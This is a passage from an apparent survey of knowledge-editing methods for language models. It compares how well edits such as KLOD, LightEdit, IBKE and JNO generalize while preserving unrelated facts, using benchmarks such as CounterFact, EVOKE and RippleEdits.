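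The scoring rule may explain the remaining locality gap, between 10.3 and 1.02, because the 2023 rule also counts changes that the two-object rule does not. It is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between 78.6 and 1.02, since ROME's locality score was higher under the 2023 rule.

Both the method and the layer differ in the comparison between FT-L and ROME. Meng and colleagues chose layer 21 for fine-tuning in a separate search, while ROME edits a much earlier layer of GPT-J. Yao and colleagues, however, describe FT-L as changing the same position as ROME.

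### After 3,000 edits in one model

Recent work focuses on models that receive many edits without a reset. *KLOD*, from August 2026, introduces a fine-tuning method of the same name and compares it with others after 3,000 edits. Its closest competitor is LocFT-BF, from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2026) by Yang and colleagues. LocFT-BF fine-tunes a single weight matrix and cycles through all the edits in shuffled batches, whereas older methods finish one edit before starting the next. KLOD uses the same procedure with a different loss.

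The usual loss, −log p, keeps rewarding a higher probability p for the new answer, even when p is already close to one. It also places no limit on how the probabilities of the other answers change relative to each other. KLOD replaces it with a sum of three terms. For each token of the new answer, the first term is

$$\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The first term is zero once the answer's probability p reaches the threshold α, normally 0.85, so the loss stops pushing p up. The second term, with a weight λ<sub>nt</sub> of 0.6, penalizes the KL divergence between the probabilities of all tokens except the new answer's before and after the edit, rescaled to sum to one. The third, with a weight λ<sub>prefix</sub> of 1.2, penalizes changes in the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

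Suppose the unedited model assigns a probability of 60% to physics as Curie's field, 30% to chemistry, 10% to other answers, and almost nothing to medicine. If an edit raises medicine to 85% and the second term works perfectly, the remaining 15% divides in the old proportions, with 9% for physics, 4.5% for chemistry and 1.5% for the other answers.

None of these terms uses a question about another subject. If KLOD protects neighbours, it does so only by limiting what changes on the edit prompt itself. The CounterFact results, under the strict rules, were:

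| After 3,000 CounterFact edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B** | | | |
| ROME | 15.42 | 3.73 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 |
| KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| ROME | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.63 | 55.20 | 8.13 |
| KLOD | 99.60 | 68.10 | 29.45 |

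ROME avoided the trade-off with fewer edits, but after 3,000 edits its generalization and locality scores both collapsed. AlphaEdit's scores on Qwen also collapsed together. This suggests that the edits broke the model rather than improving one score while lowering the other.

On Llama3, KLOD scored 8.5 points lower than LocFT-BF on generalization but 43 points higher on locality. The trade-off also appeared in the averages over three runs with different random seeds, where KLOD scored 46.8 on generalization and 46.5 on locality, while LocFT-BF scored 56.8 and 1.9. Even so, KLOD changed more than half of the predictions it should have left alone.

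### The price of a point of locality

Editing methods differ in many ways at once, such as which layer they edit and how they are trained. Changing one setting of a single method therefore gives clearer evidence than comparing methods. *KLOD* reports such tests for each of its three settings on Llama3 with CounterFact.

| Setting | Change | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold α | 0.85 → 1.0 | 47.37 → 62.35 | 44.75 → 19.48 |
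| λ<sub>nt</sub>, weight on the other answers | 0.2 → 0.8 | 48.23 → 45.07 | 35.33 → 47.42 |
| λ<sub>prefix</sub>, weight on the prompt | 0.5 → 1.5 | 48.37 → 46.20 | 44.25 → 44.97 |

Adjusting this method's settings clearly trades generalization for locality, but the rate depends on the setting. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.85 reduces generalization by about 0.6 points for each point of locality gained. Raising λ<sub>nt</sub> reduces it by about 0.26 points, and raising λ<sub>prefix</sub> by about 3.

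The trade-off also became steeper as λ<sub>nt</sub> increased. Raising λ<sub>nt</sub> from 0.2 to 0.6 increased locality by 9.4 points and reduced generalization by 0.9, which is no more than the variation between random seeds. Raising it further to 0.8 increased locality by 2.7 points and reduced generalization by 2.3.

In KLOD, the threshold mainly controls how strong the edit is, while the second and third terms limit what else may change. Without those two terms, KLOD scored 61.73 for generalization and 2.02 for locality. With both terms and a threshold of 1.0, generalization was slightly higher, at 62.35, and locality was 19.48. This version beat LocFT-BF and AlphaEdit on both scores. Changing the threshold trades one score against the other, but the two protective terms seem to make better combinations of the scores possible.

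In a test on zsRE with 500 edits, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 increased generalization from 85.03 to 89.75, while locality stayed at about 88.6. Locality may have held steady partly because zsRE's random questions reveal little spillover, although this test also used far fewer edits.

### Gains on both scores

On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD beat LocFT-BF by 12.9 points on generalization and 21.3 on locality, so KLOD's kind of protection does not always lead to the trade-off seen between the two methods on Llama3. *KLOD* does not establish why the results differ between the models, and the two runs also edited different layers, 22 in Llama3 and 6 in Qwen.

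The trade-off reappears on Qwen as the number of edits grows. KLOD scored 56.30 for generalization and 44.90 for locality after 500 edits, 63.45 and 34.10 after 1,000, and 68.10 and 29.45 after 3,000. One possible explanation is that training on more edits makes the model more likely to give new answers in general, which would improve its results on paraphrased prompts but worsen them on prompts about neighbouring facts.

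After so many edits, a low locality score reflects more than the kind of spillover seen after a single edit. In the Llama3 run, KLOD changed 55.25% of the predictions in the locality test. Only 12.02 points of this came from the model answering a prompt about a neighbour with the new object from that neighbour's own edit. If the Gazi University edit were among the 3,000, for example, these cases would include an Ankara organization being placed in Glasgow. The other 43.23 points could include objects from the other 2,999 edits as well as more general damage, and the analysis does not separate them.

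Methods that leave the weights alone avoid most of this accumulation. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, introduced LightEdit, which stores edits in a list and uses a trained selector to decide which of them bear on a question. It puts those edits in the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. After 1,000 CounterFact edits on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they report these scores, here as percentages:

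| After 1,000 CounterFact edits | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.1 | 53.3 |
| LTE | 85.6 | 79.5 |
| LightEdit | 81.4 | 97.8 |

GRACE, which stores edits in a separate lookup table, had perfect locality but generalized no better than the unedited model. LTE also retrieves stored edits but fine-tunes the model to use them. It generalized slightly better than LightEdit, but its locality was considerably worse.

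LightEdit's selector, which decides when an edit applies, seems to be the main reason the method avoids trading generalization against locality. On zsRE, removing the selector lowered locality from 99.7 to 46.1 and generalization from 94.8 to 91.1.

Better training examples can have the same effect on methods that change the weights. Chen and colleagues propose IBKE, an editor that uses a helper network like MEND. It passes the gradient for an edit through a small representation, and a penalty with weight β limits how much information that representation carries. This should discard details of one wording and keep what matters for related questions. Another loss term penalizes changes in answers to unrelated questions.

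They trained IBKE and MEND on UniEdit, then trained them again with 512 added examples from each of CounterFact, zsRE and MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions:

| Qwen3-8B on CounterFact | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 46.07 | 99.61 |
| AlphaEdit | 44.96 | 99.81 |
| MEND | 45.35 | 83.54 |
| MEND with added examples | 65.16 | 89.59 |
| IBKE | 55.03 | 77.47 |
| IBKE with added examples | 84.26 | 93.77 |

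Without the added examples, IBKE showed the usual trade-off, with better generalization than ROME but much lower locality. Adding them raised its generalization by 29 points and its locality by 16. MEND also improved on both scores, whereas in 2022 training on CounterFact had severely reduced its locality. The later training probably included CounterFact's neighbour questions, which would train a helper network to leave neighbouring facts unchanged, but the difference in scoring makes this hard to confirm.

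These scores are not comparable with KLOD's because locality here counts an answer as preserved if it is still among the top five predictions. An answer can therefore fall from first place to fifth without lowering the score. Chen and colleagues leave long runs of edits to future work.

Even β controls the trade-off only over part of its range. In tests on GPT-2 XL, averaged over four datasets, locality was usually highest at β = 0.1 and generalization at β = 1. At β = 10, reliability, generalization and locality all fell, because the representation carried too little information about the edit.

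### The effect of teacher forcing

KLOD's main scores come from teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens. If the answer is "New York City", the model only has to produce "City" when given "New York". In ordinary use, the model has to continue from the tokens it has generated itself, so one wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong. *KLOD* cites *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025), which showed that this kind of test can overstate how well editing works.

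*KLOD* checked its results by having the edited Llama3 models generate answers freely for 500 of the 3,000 CounterFact edits. An answer counted only if it matched the new object exactly, apart from details such as punctuation.

| Generalization on Llama3-8B | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 59.40 | 52.20 |
| LocFT-BF | 55.83 | 53.00 |
| KLOD, α = 0.85 | 47.37 | 48.00 |
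| KLOD, α = 1.0 | 62.35 | 61.60 |

KLOD's threshold has almost the same effect on generalization in both tests. The gap between LocFT-BF and the standard version of KLOD shrinks from 8.5 points to 5, but with only 500 cases, a change of that size could be due to chance.

However, this check is easy to pass on CounterFact, because only 40 of the 3,000 new answers have more than one token and teacher forcing doesn't help with a one-token answer. Teacher forcing therefore can't explain much of AlphaEdit's drop, or the larger drop in its reliability, from 80.33 to 66.60. A more likely cause is that the model gives the right word and then continues with other text, so its output fails an exact match.

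On zsRE, 77% of the new answers have several tokens, so teacher forcing could matter far more there. In a stricter zsRE test in *KLOD*, where every token must be right, reliability stays above 99.5%. But the model still sees the correct earlier tokens in that test, and the test covers the edit prompts, not the paraphrases. *KLOD*'s zsRE generalization score of 86.85 on Llama3 may therefore be too high. There is no free-generation locality score for either dataset.

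## What the standard tests miss: same-subject errors, primed prompts and implied facts

An edit can pass even a strict version of the usual tests and still be bad. Those tests reword the edited question and ask about other subjects, with each question asked on its own. They don't check whether the edit leaves other facts about the same subject intact, what happens when the edited fact appears earlier in the text, or whether the model correctly infers what follows from the new fact.

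### Mentioning the edited fact first

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used the ROME editing method to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. If the text mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with Rome. To measure such effects, they built CounterFact+, which puts the edit sentence before each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. For example, when an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is" follows a sentence stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is English.

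They made one edit at a time and used the two-object rule, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Neighbourhood score | GPT-2 XL, plain | GPT-2 XL, primed | GPT-J, plain | GPT-J, primed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Norm-limited fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

MEMIT has the best locality of the three methods on plain prompts, but priming the prompts reverses the ranking and puts norm-limited fine-tuning first.

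The unedited models also do worse on primed prompts, so editing can't be the only cause. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, and the added sentence ends with the wrong answer. This tendency explains only part of the drop, because priming lowers the edited models' scores more. On GPT-J, ROME scores 0.04 below the unedited model without priming and 0.30 below it with priming. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.23 for MEMIT and from 0.04 to 0.09 for norm-limited fine-tuning.

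Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' predictions. This largely avoids the problem, because both models are given the same primed prompt. On GPT-J, priming increased the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for norm-limited fine-tuning. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) likewise proposes replacing pass-or-fail locality scores with a continuous measure of how much the model's behaviour changes.

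The reversal doesn't make norm-limited fine-tuning the better editor. Its edits hold on fewer than half of CounterFact's paraphrases, and a weak edit probably has less influence on the text that follows. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT edits work because the edited model pays too much attention to the edited material. If so, reducing the priming effect might also weaken the edit.

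Methods that don't change the model's weights are vulnerable too. When Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-J, SERAC scored 39.18, compared with 98.89 on ordinary CounterFact prompts. SERAC's classifier probably matched the added sentence to the stored edit and sent the question to the small model.

### Other facts about the same subject

Neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) introduced EVOKE, a benchmark that also includes prompts with the same subject and a different relation. One of its edits changes the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia. The same-subject prompt is "The profession of Spike Hughes is", and an ordinary neighbourhood prompt is about where Max Mosley, another Londoner, comes from.

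Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, ran both tests after single edits. They counted an error whenever the new object was more probable than the correct answer. An error on the first prompt therefore means that the model ranks "Philadelphia" above "musician", though it might actually write something else. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error rates in percent were:

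| Llama-3.1-8B on EVOKE | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.18 | 10.44 |
| MEND | 25.98 | 60.12 |
| ROME | 57.42 | 15.50 |
| MEMIT | 72.93 | 18.28 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.21 | 92.22 |

Across Llama, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, MEMIT's error rate was 70 to 75% on prompts about the same subject as the edit and 18 to 21% on prompts about other subjects. The unedited models already had an error rate of 10 to 16% on the prompts about other subjects, so the 18 to 21% overstates the damage from editing. CounterFact's neighbourhood score covers only prompts about other subjects, so it misses most of the spillover from a MEMIT edit.

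MEND shows the opposite pattern, with far more errors on other subjects, so which method looks more local depends on which facts the test covers. ROME and MEMIT use keys that identify only the subject, which fits their pattern of errors. Ye and colleagues point out that the edit is equally consistent with two rules, "change where Hughes comes from" and "answer Philadelphia whenever Hughes comes up".

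Better tuning may avoid some of this damage. MEMIT searches for its new value vector in large steps, then shrinks the result if it is too long. Ye and colleagues found that this produces vectors unlike the model's normal ones. They reduced the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. On Llama, this version beat MEMIT-LTI, a variant designed to reduce same-subject errors, on every measure they compared.

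Yao and colleagues had reported a much milder result in 2023. They asked GPT-J about another attribute of each edited subject, such as which country Grant Hill represents after an edit to the sport he plays. MEMIT left 86.78% of the answers unchanged and ROME 78.94%. But they tested only 804 items, each with one randomly chosen unrelated relation, and some of these relations, such as gender, have very few plausible answers. They also compared the model's output with its output before the edit, whether or not that was correct. If the model continued "The profession of Spike Hughes is" with "a" both before and after the edit, comparing first words would show no change even if "Philadelphia" had become more likely than "musician".

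The difference between GPT-J and newer models is unlikely to be the main reason. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also tested other facts about the edited subject on GPT-J, but kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. In the paper's set of randomly chosen facts, the model answered only 39.9% of these questions correctly after MEMIT edits and 39.4% after ROME edits.

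### Facts that should change with the edit

That test is part of RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built mainly to check whether a model updates the facts that follow from an edit. It has six criteria. The paper illustrates them with an edit that gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | Example question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes, to include Prince |
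| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes, to include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, since Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes, since this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | No, Tyka Nelson still is |
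| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The abstract says the benchmark has 5,000 edits, but the breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the original prompt.

Even so, the average scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38 to 66. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5 for logical generalization, about 38 for each kind of composition and 37.6 for relation specificity. Its edits therefore often failed to update implied facts and also changed facts that should have stayed the same. In a sample of failed answers, the model gave its old answer at most 32% of the time, whichever method and model were tested. Otherwise it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or declined to give one. When an edit fails to update an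 implied fact, it therefore usually makes the model's answer worse, and a test of paraphrases and neighbours would not catch this.

A simple form of in-context editing, which introduces the new fact with "Imagine that", beat ROME by an average of more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 on LLaMA. On the random facts with LLaMA, it scored 71.1 to ROME's 54.3 on logical generalization and 69.6 to 38.9 on relation specificity. However, RippleEdits doesn't include the kind of neighbour found in CounterFact, on which IKE, a similar method, did poorly.

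Yao and colleagues tested implied facts under the name portability. One edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the model should then infer that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student, not Dublin. Their results on GPT-J were:

| GPT-J | Alias of the subject | One-step inference | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 88.77 | 55.38 | 92.96 |
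| MEND | 42.45 | 11.34 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 37.42 | 50.91 | 46.42 |
| MEMIT | 27.73 | 52.74 | 47.67 |
| SERAC | 17.79 | 5.53 | 1.30 |

SERAC had scored about 90 for generalization and 99.9 for locality on zsRE, the dataset these questions extend. Its classifier recognizes rewordings of an edited fact well but often misses questions about the fact's consequences.

The alias scores seem to conflict with those on RippleEdits, where every method scored at least 86.8. This is probably because Cohen and colleagues dropped any question the model could not answer before the edit, which removes aliases it doesn't recognize. Many RippleEdits aliases may also resemble the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does.

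### Generalization follows meaning, not wording

These tests show that a question's similarity to the edited fact doesn't determine whether its answer should change. Generalization requires changing the answer to the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records, even though it doesn't mention Prince, while locality requires preserving the answer to the question about Prince's mother. An editor that relies on similar wording or similar keys will get some of these questions wrong, however well it is tuned.

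Which other facts an edit should change is sometimes a matter of judgement. If Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may or may not change. Cohen and colleagues settled such cases with handwritten rules for 54 relations. They tested only facts within two steps of the edit, so they did not check, for instance, whether changing the capital of France affects the population of Poland. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) makes the related criticism that a list of related facts drawn up in advance cannot reveal unexpected damage elsewhere.

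Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of the model that predicts which facts change together. For an original fact with question q<sub>x</sub> and answer a<sub>x</sub>, and a related fact with q<sub>y</sub> and a<sub>y</sub>, they computed

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

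Each gradient shows which parameter changes would make that answer more probable. A value near 1 means the two facts depend on the parameters in similar ways, so editing one should affect the other.

After ROME and MEMIT edits, this similarity correlated with success on implied facts at up to 0.85. The data form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the difference between successful and failed edits, so that difference may explain part of the correlation.

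Gradient similarity also helps explain some strange errors. Models edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. A model might also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks.

However, there was no significant correlation for the two criteria where answers should stay the same. If shared parameters fully explained spillover, edits should have damaged facts with more similar gradients more. Gradient similarity may predict where an edit spreads usefully, but it doesn't explain the damage by itself.

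### Planning both kinds of fact together

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Better updating did not require more damage, since GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, had both the most correct updates (68.2%) and the least damage (54.5%).

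Their own method, JNO, starts with a list of facts to change, including consequences of the edit, and a list of facts to keep. It then chooses the new values v<sub>i</sub> for all the facts to change together, by minimizing

$$\sum_i-\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\,\|v_i-Wk_i\|^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,\|v_i-v_j\|^2$$

The first term rewards the right answer for each fact. The second limits how far each value moves, with a tighter limit when d<sub>i</sub> is high, which means the fact's key points in nearly the same direction as a key to be protected. The third keeps the values for similar keys close together, because a single matrix cannot easily return very different values for nearly identical keys. Before any weights are changed, a final check (the gate) rejects the edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers.

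On LLaMA3, after 839 RippleEdits edits in batches of ten, the scores were:

| LLaMA3-8B on RippleEdits | Reliability | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |
| JNO without the second term | 94.8 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 56.1 |
| JNO without the third term | 95.0 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 68.3 |
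| JNO without the gate | 98.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 |

Removing the protective second term lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points and did not improve results on implied facts. The method's drawback is its reliability, which is about 3% lower than the best competitor's because the gate rejects 3.7% of edits.

JNO's improvement barely shows on CounterFact, where its lead over the best competing score on LLaMA3 was 1.2 points for generalization and 1.6 for locality. On RippleEdits, its lead was 9.0 points for logical generalization and 13.7 for relation specificity. But the RippleEdits gains may be somewhat inflated, because the scores may partly reflect facts that JNO edited directly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that holding some implied facts out of the editing lists would make a stronger test. The method also can't guarantee the right result for facts on neither list.

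### What one edited sentence can determine

Ye and colleagues argue that this last problem is general. The data for an edit might be a sentence such as "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia", with no question about the food of Hughes's home city. Many models can fit that sentence perfectly and still disagree about the food. The edited model's answer therefore depends on the original model and on details of the editing method, such as the layer it edits or the size of its steps.

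This means success isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't make success unlikely. Paraphrases usually aren't in the edit data either, and ROME handles most of them. The same reasoning applies to locality, since the edit sentence doesn't include the fact that Hughes is still a musician.

They propose relying on the model's own reasoning. If the edit installs the new fact and the model already knows what food Philadelphia is famous for, it can combine the two when it answers. Ye and colleagues put such questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages, with no instruction to reason step by step. They had another language model grade how well each answer used the new fact, then converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 after ROME edits and 60.8 after MEMIT edits, compared with 6.4 unedited. Most ROME answers received either the top grade (56.7%) or the lowest (24.2%).

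Chat models can apparently reason from an edited fact more often than one would expect from the literature on completion tests. The contrast is smaller within this experiment, because the same ROME-edited model, when completing these questions as plain text, ranked the edit's new object above the correct final answer in only 30.2% of cases. The two tests also measure different things, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much the chat format helped.

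Ye and colleagues graded chat answers only for use of the new fact and for fluency, so they did not measure locality in chat. All their same-subject and neighbourhood results come from completion prompts. One of their examples suggests that the same-subject problem persists in chat. After an edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play by Federico García Lorca, to Tamil, the model correctly listed places where Tamil is an official language but also described the play as a Tamil epic poem.
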